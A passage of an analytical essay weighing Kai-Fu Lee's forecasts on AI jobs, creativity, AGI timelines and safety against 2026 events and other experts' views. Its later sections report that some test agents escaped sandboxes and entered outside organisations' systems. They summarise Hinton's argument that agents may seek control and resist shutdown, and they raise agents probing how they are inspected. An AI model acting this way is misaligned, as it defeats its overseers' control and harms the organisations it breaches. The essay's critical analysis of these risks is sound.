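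He also told his August audience to do what they love, learn to use AI well, and become people whom others can hold accountable and therefore trust to manage AI. Xinhuanet headlined its November interview with the last point, that the AI era needs people who can "manage AI" (管理AI). This is the role of the DRI in his own company. The advice is good for whoever gets such a job, but if one such person can outperform a team, there will be fewer of these jobs than the team jobs they replace.

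### Does AI lack a "right brain"?

In August, Lee gave separate advice to exceptionally talented young people, those who hope to found the next ByteDance or Google. He told them to cherish the "right brain", meaning intuitive and creative thinking, because AI beats people at "left brain" work but has no right brain. He said AI models could never have produced the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT on their own. The two halves of the brain are a popular metaphor, so his claim should be judged by what AI produces. Lee has long held this view. In 2017 he wrote that AI "can only optimize problems defined by humans", and in 2019 that it could not invent as scientists, novelists and artists can.

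Three months after the August talk, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

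Lee could fairly point out that a mathematician took part, that people had posed the question long before, and that a computer could check whether an answer was right. Those points fit his 2017 wording, but not the claim that AI has no capacity for creative thinking, since generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof by the methods they knew. People had a smaller part in another result from the same week. Three computer scientists published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Scott Aaronson discusses their paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

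The iPhone is a different kind of achievement, because its makers had to guess what millions of people would want before anyone asked for it, and no proof checker could have tested their guess. Lee may still be right about that sort of invention, but he was too confident about science, which he listed in 2019 among the jobs "not at risk at all". In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs that Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published in October 2026, about 70 per cent of respondents said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen.

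### Who would pay for care work?

Lee has always admitted that creative work can employ only a few people. His answer to mass job displacement is care work, which he described in 2019 as a much larger group of jobs. He described to IEEE Spectrum a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis and a person explains it, listens to the patient and reassures them. These carers would need about four years of education, compared with ten for a doctor. Health care would become cheaper, patients would get more than five minutes of someone's time, and the number of carers would rise sharply.

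It is plausible that more care will be needed, but less certain that the work will pay well. A carer can look after only so many people in a day, so wages depend on what patients, families or the state will spend. Lee expected AI to create trillions of dollars in wealth, some of which consumers would spend on personal services, and wrote that some of the new jobs "will even be highly paid". But his own point about bargaining power implies that if millions of displaced workers enter care at once, they will push its wages down unless somebody adds money. Displaced workers also don't necessarily go into care. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

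Lee used to propose ways to help workers displaced by AI. In the Washington Post column he rejected giving everyone $10,000, because most displaced workers could not guess which occupations would last, and would retrain for one that AI was about to take. He gave the example of a truck driver who had already lost a factory job. He wanted the state to guarantee food, shelter and basic health care, to train people for social work, teaching and similar jobs, and to consider paying volunteers. *AI Superpowers* turned part of this into a "social investment stipend" for people who do care work or study, funded by taxes on the companies that profit from AI. He told Quartz that China and the United States could afford this because they had the biggest companies, and that weaker countries would end up living on aid from one or the other. Two years later he added that companies and AI's richest beneficiaries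 should help pay for retraining.

In an online review of the book, Prometheus Root calls the stipend more hopeful than rigorous. That is fair, because its success depends on how large the payment and the tax are. Still, the stipend addressed the right problem. In Beijing Daily's account of the August event, Lee recommends care work to the public but offers no plan for paying the people who take it up.

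## When AGI will come and how dangerous it is

In 2020 Lee thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was so distant that talk of it mainly frightened people. He said in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI* that AGI was "many decades away", with no known algorithms for it and no clear engineering route to it. Reaching it would take a series of breakthroughs, each at least as big as deep learning, the method of training layered neural networks behind most modern AI. Machines would have to learn across many domains, understand natural language, reason with common sense, plan, and learn from a few examples.

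Language models could do most of this, at least passably, within about four years. They needed no new invention on that scale, because the transformer already existed and developers mostly built larger ones and trained them on more text. Lee did say he could not rule out scientific surprises, but he missed how far the existing method could go.

By December 2024, Lee was citing an estimate from Epoch AI that put AGI at around 2030, which he called "quite reliable". This comes from the transcript in Sun (2024), whose headline, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*, implies about 2031. As Lee explained it, Epoch estimated when AI would improve again by as much as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI took four years to make the first improvement, from 2019 to 2023, so a date of 2030 allows seven years for the second.

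The slower pace matches what Lee said about scaling in the same conversation. He said that the supply of text was limited, and that a developer who went from 100,000 to 200,000 chips might gain little because the chips would spend so much time passing data to one another. He hoped that reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, would make up some of the difference. The estimate assumes that a second jump of that size would lead to AGI, which nobody has shown. Lee added that AI would eventually do more things than people can, but perhaps never everything they can.

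### What "90 per cent" measures

At the 2025 TED AI conference in San Francisco, Lee gave his own definition of AGI as "AI doing 90% of tasks better than 90% of humans", according to Goldfisher in *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*. He used the 90% figure differently in his February 2026 dialogue with Jiang Changjian. According to Fudan's summary (Lee), he expected AI to be able to complete 90% of human tasks within two to three years, that is, by 2028 or 2029.

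The TED definition requires AI to do better than nine people in ten at 90 per cent of tasks, while the February forecast requires only that it do 90 per cent of tasks well enough to count as finished.

An AI can meet either condition without meeting the other. Almost anyone can book a train ticket, so an AI may book one perfectly well without doing it better than 90 per cent of people. Most people cannot even start to prove a hard theorem, so an AI could outdo nearly all of them and still fail to prove it. The TED bar is therefore high for everyday tasks and low for specialised ones. An AI that drafts contracts better than 90 per cent of humanity could be worse than every practising lawyer. If Lee meant 90 per cent of the people who do a task for a living, his definition is much more demanding.

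An AI that passed the February test would still leave a good deal undone. If a project needs ten different tasks picked at random, the chance that the AI can do all of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so about two projects in three would need a person somewhere. That agrees with Lee's remark in the same dialogue that people and AI will achieve most in combination. The forecast also cannot cover physical work on equal terms, because he said in August that robots were far behind AI models. As a forecast about work done at a computer it looks reasonable, but the summary does not call the result AGI, and readers should not take it as a prediction of AGI by 2028.

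Lee has misjudged the pace of AI in both directions, so his current dates could be well off either way. He told the Financial Times that he had expected "slower growth over 10 or 20 years", but that AI had matured within three. At TED AI, the journalist Steven Levy reminded him that he had once predicted human-level speech transcription within five years, and had made the same prediction five years later.

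### Misuse and safety engineering

At TED AI, Lee said that he worried more about people misusing AGI than about machines becoming self-aware. In an earlier ranking of AI's dangers, he called autonomous weapons "the single largest danger," according to Analytics India Magazine, because war is the only setting in which people train AI to kill. He said drones that find their targets by face or phone signal could become cheap enough for terrorists to use for genocide, and he wanted governments to ban or regulate such weapons. The next dangers he listed were, in order, systems that pursue one goal regardless of the harm they cause, AI decisions that nobody can explain, and the exposure of personal data.

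This is a serious position because people who intend mass murder already exist, and it is clear why a terrorist would want such a drone without any theory of machine motives. Lee also argued in 2020 that a superintelligence would not form by accident, for example by self-driving cars suddenly "waking up" and banding together. If loss of control is a fault in a machine, engineers can work on it as they work on faults in aircraft, and the time the public spends dreading extinction makes no one safer.

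But misuse should be compared with the danger of a system fixed on one goal, not with self-awareness. Lee's example of such a system was YouTube, which recommends whatever a viewer is likely to click on, however harmful. An agent that can write code and log in to a company's accounts could do far more damage through the same fault, without malice or consciousness. This is much closer than the film version to what worries researchers about loss of control.

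Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He argues that a capable agent may seek more control and try to avoid being switched off without anyone having asked it to, because both will help it achieve whatever goal it has. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Apart from a baby and its mother, he could think of very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

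When Hinton's warnings came up in the February dialogue, Lee called for a "safety engineering mindset" instead of "lingering in fear", according to the Global AI Innovation Governance Center's reproduction of a text from his WeChat account. He wanted independent safety mechanisms, which can stop a system without relying on the system itself. He also wanted explainability, or ways to find out why a model did what it did, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a program can run without reaching anything outside.

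All of these are worth having, and Hinton would hardly object to them. But the published versions give only an outline of Lee's answer, which doesn't address Hinton's main point. Unlike a bridge, a sufficiently capable agent might look for weaknesses in how it is inspected. If it did, a safeguard's success on last year's model would be poor evidence that it would work on next year's.

At the investment fair in September 2026, Lee also said that agents could spot risks and sort evidence but that the final judgement must stay with people, because "AI cannot bear responsibility" (AI 没有办法承担责任), according to IT Home's *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任* (2026). This is a sound rule about who answers for a decision, but it is weaker as protection, because a manager whose agents work around the clock cannot check everything they do, and blaming the manager afterwards does not undo the harm.

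### The forecast about American companies

Lee told the Financial Times early in 2026 that a future bad outcome from AI was "almost certain" to come from an American company. He argued that American companies rush and pay less attention to safety because they expect the winner to take all, and that they are "playing with more dangerous weapons" because their models are more advanced. He said the harm might come from bad actors or from a mistake that unintentionally left an opening.

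The Chinese version replaces the open door with something more dramatic, a system that goes out of control because of a program error (因程序错误失控). *Shikong* (失控), "losing control", is an ordinary word that Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car. The state-run Science and Technology Daily used it in a 2026 headline about that year's incidents, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*. The word's appearance in the Chinese version does not show that Lee had adopted Hinton's view.

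In 2026, agents that American companies were testing entered the systems of outside organisations. Some broke out of isolated test environments, while others got through because the isolation was badly set up. Yicai's *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

Lee's forecast came true within months, but it was a fairly easy one to make. The most advanced models were American, so someone who thought Chinese and American companies were equally careful would have made the same prediction. Separating carelessness from capability would require giving equally capable Chinese models the same tests and publishing the results, because a developer that tests or discloses less will have fewer known incidents.

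The same events count against his confidence in sandboxes. Isolation was one of the safeguards he offered in reply to Hinton, and it failed at companies with large safety teams and a strong interest in making it work. Lee could answer that this failure calls for better sandboxes and several independent barriers, and good safety engineering assumes that any one barrier will fail. Even so, his advice not to linger in fear seems at odds with "almost certain" harm from the leading companies.

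Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at Renmin University who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, was more pessimistic. According to Guancha, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct "has always existed", and that people must never forget their duty to control AI. Three weeks later, at a forum on AI ethics covered by China News Service, he said his team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models, which learn from human text. He concluded that many risks had not yet appeared and that isolated defences would not cover them.

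Counting categories doesn't show how likely each one is, and some of the 176 may never appear in a machine. But Zeng has identified a real gap in Lee's answer, since engineers design barriers against the failures they know about. Zeng proposes building models with a sense of self, empathy and the ability to take another's point of view, so that moral judgement comes from within and outside rules support it. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Zeng's view also shows that fear of extinction is not confined to Americans, though Lee's remarks on the two countries might suggest it is.

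Lee's charge of carelessness has support from inside the American companies. Yicai reports that a researcher who had recently left Anthropic accused both that company and OpenAI of pushing towards self-improving superintelligence without adequate safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the criticism and put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade above 10 per cent. Both researchers share Lee's view that the companies are moving too fast, though they disagree with him about the possible consequences.

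On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lee's account of the race does not predict this, because a company that believed every week might decide the race would not give up six of them. But the sacrifice was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lee's charge does not fit every American company, but the pressure he describes is real.

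### Can someone who fears misuse support open weights?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for abuse, block users or withdraw the model, and anyone with modest skill can train the safety behaviour out of a copy. Lee fears misuse above all, but he is one of the best-known advocates of open-weight models, so he needs an argument that the benefits outweigh this risk.

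Lee told the TED AI audience that open-source AI was necessary for transparency. This is his argument that bears most on safety, and it has some merit. Outside researchers can examine an open model's parameters, test it without the developer's permission and publish what they find. Open models also prevent a few companies from deciding by themselves what everyone else can know about AI.

In December 2024, when 01.AI was still selling closed models, Lee had been more sceptical. He said open-source developers share the model and its parameters "but the training process is a black box". That is correct, and it limits what outsiders can learn about where a model's faults came from. His later arguments are mostly commercial. In the Bloomberg interview he praised open models because they are free and let companies keep secret data in-house. "We take it, we do whatever we want," he said. That same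 freedom makes open models attractive to criminals. In a September 2026 interview with the Securities Times, he called the release of Chinese models an extremely successful strategy.

By Lee's own estimate, Chinese models trail American ones by six to 12 months. If so, a model that anyone can download should be able to do by about November 2027 whatever a closed American model could do in November 2026, with no company filtering the requests. Bill Gates, who like Lee stresses misuse, said that autumn in an interview Huxiu published in Chinese that models had crossed some dangerous thresholds in the past year, including possible use in bioterrorism. The delay gives defenders some months to prepare, and for most uses the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the harm. But transparency, Lee's only answer, is not enough for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A bad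 actor might well choose a model that nobody monitors, which is another reason to doubt that the harm must come from an American company.

### Does his calm depend on gradual progress?

Lee thinks people in China expect AI to follow a "linear trajectory". Safety engineering depends on that trajectory more than he says, because engineers learn from failures and need time to repair one system before a much stronger one replaces it. If AI begins to speed up AI research, they will have less time to do this.

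Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its recent progress in the autumn of 2026. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

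The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement, though the interview is later and may reflect newer work. The two can also both be partly true. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of research work *f* times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*).

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research speeds up only 1.8 times, because people still do the other half. If it does 90 per cent of the work at that speed, research speeds up 5.3 times. The speed-up is modest for a long time and then grows quickly as AI takes over the last human steps. A steady index in October 2026 therefore supports Lee's view of the present but is weak evidence about 2028, when he thinks AI may be able to do 90 per cent of human tasks.

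Lee's other remarks do not sound very linear either. In a June conversation with Lisa Su, CEO of the chipmaker AMD, he said that AI coding had passed a tipping point (临界点) that year, Sina Tech reported. The danger Hinton describes would remain even if progress were smooth, because companies could hand over control to agents one department at a time, with each step profitable.

### The calls for a slowdown

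In September 2026 Amodei called for governments and leading companies to slow AI development together so that people could understand its risks better, according to AFP's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Yicai's commentator was more welcoming, writing that the warnings were meant to fit a seat belt, not to slam on the brakes. The scientist Gong Ke (龚克) took a position close to Lee's in an October interview with Caixin, whose headline called a failure to develop the greatest danger. He argued that nobody should halt development in search of absolute safety and that engineers should build ethics into their designs.

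Lee is not known to have responded to the proposal. The published texts of his late-November interviews with Xinhuanet and Cover News are about how companies should adopt AI and do not mention the proposal.

If the fear of losing makes companies careless, an agreement to slow down together is the obvious remedy, because nobody who kept to it would fall behind. Gates similarly argues that each company goes at full speed because it thinks itself the best guardian of the technology, and he concludes that governments must set rules and monitor how people use the models. Lee's earlier statements on such rules are mixed. He has asked for regulation of autonomous weapons, but in 2020 he thought it naive to expect a single set of global standards for AI ethics, since no institution had the mandate to write them or the power to enforce them. He said then that countries would still have to find workable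 solutions together, and that he was devoting some of his own time to the problem.
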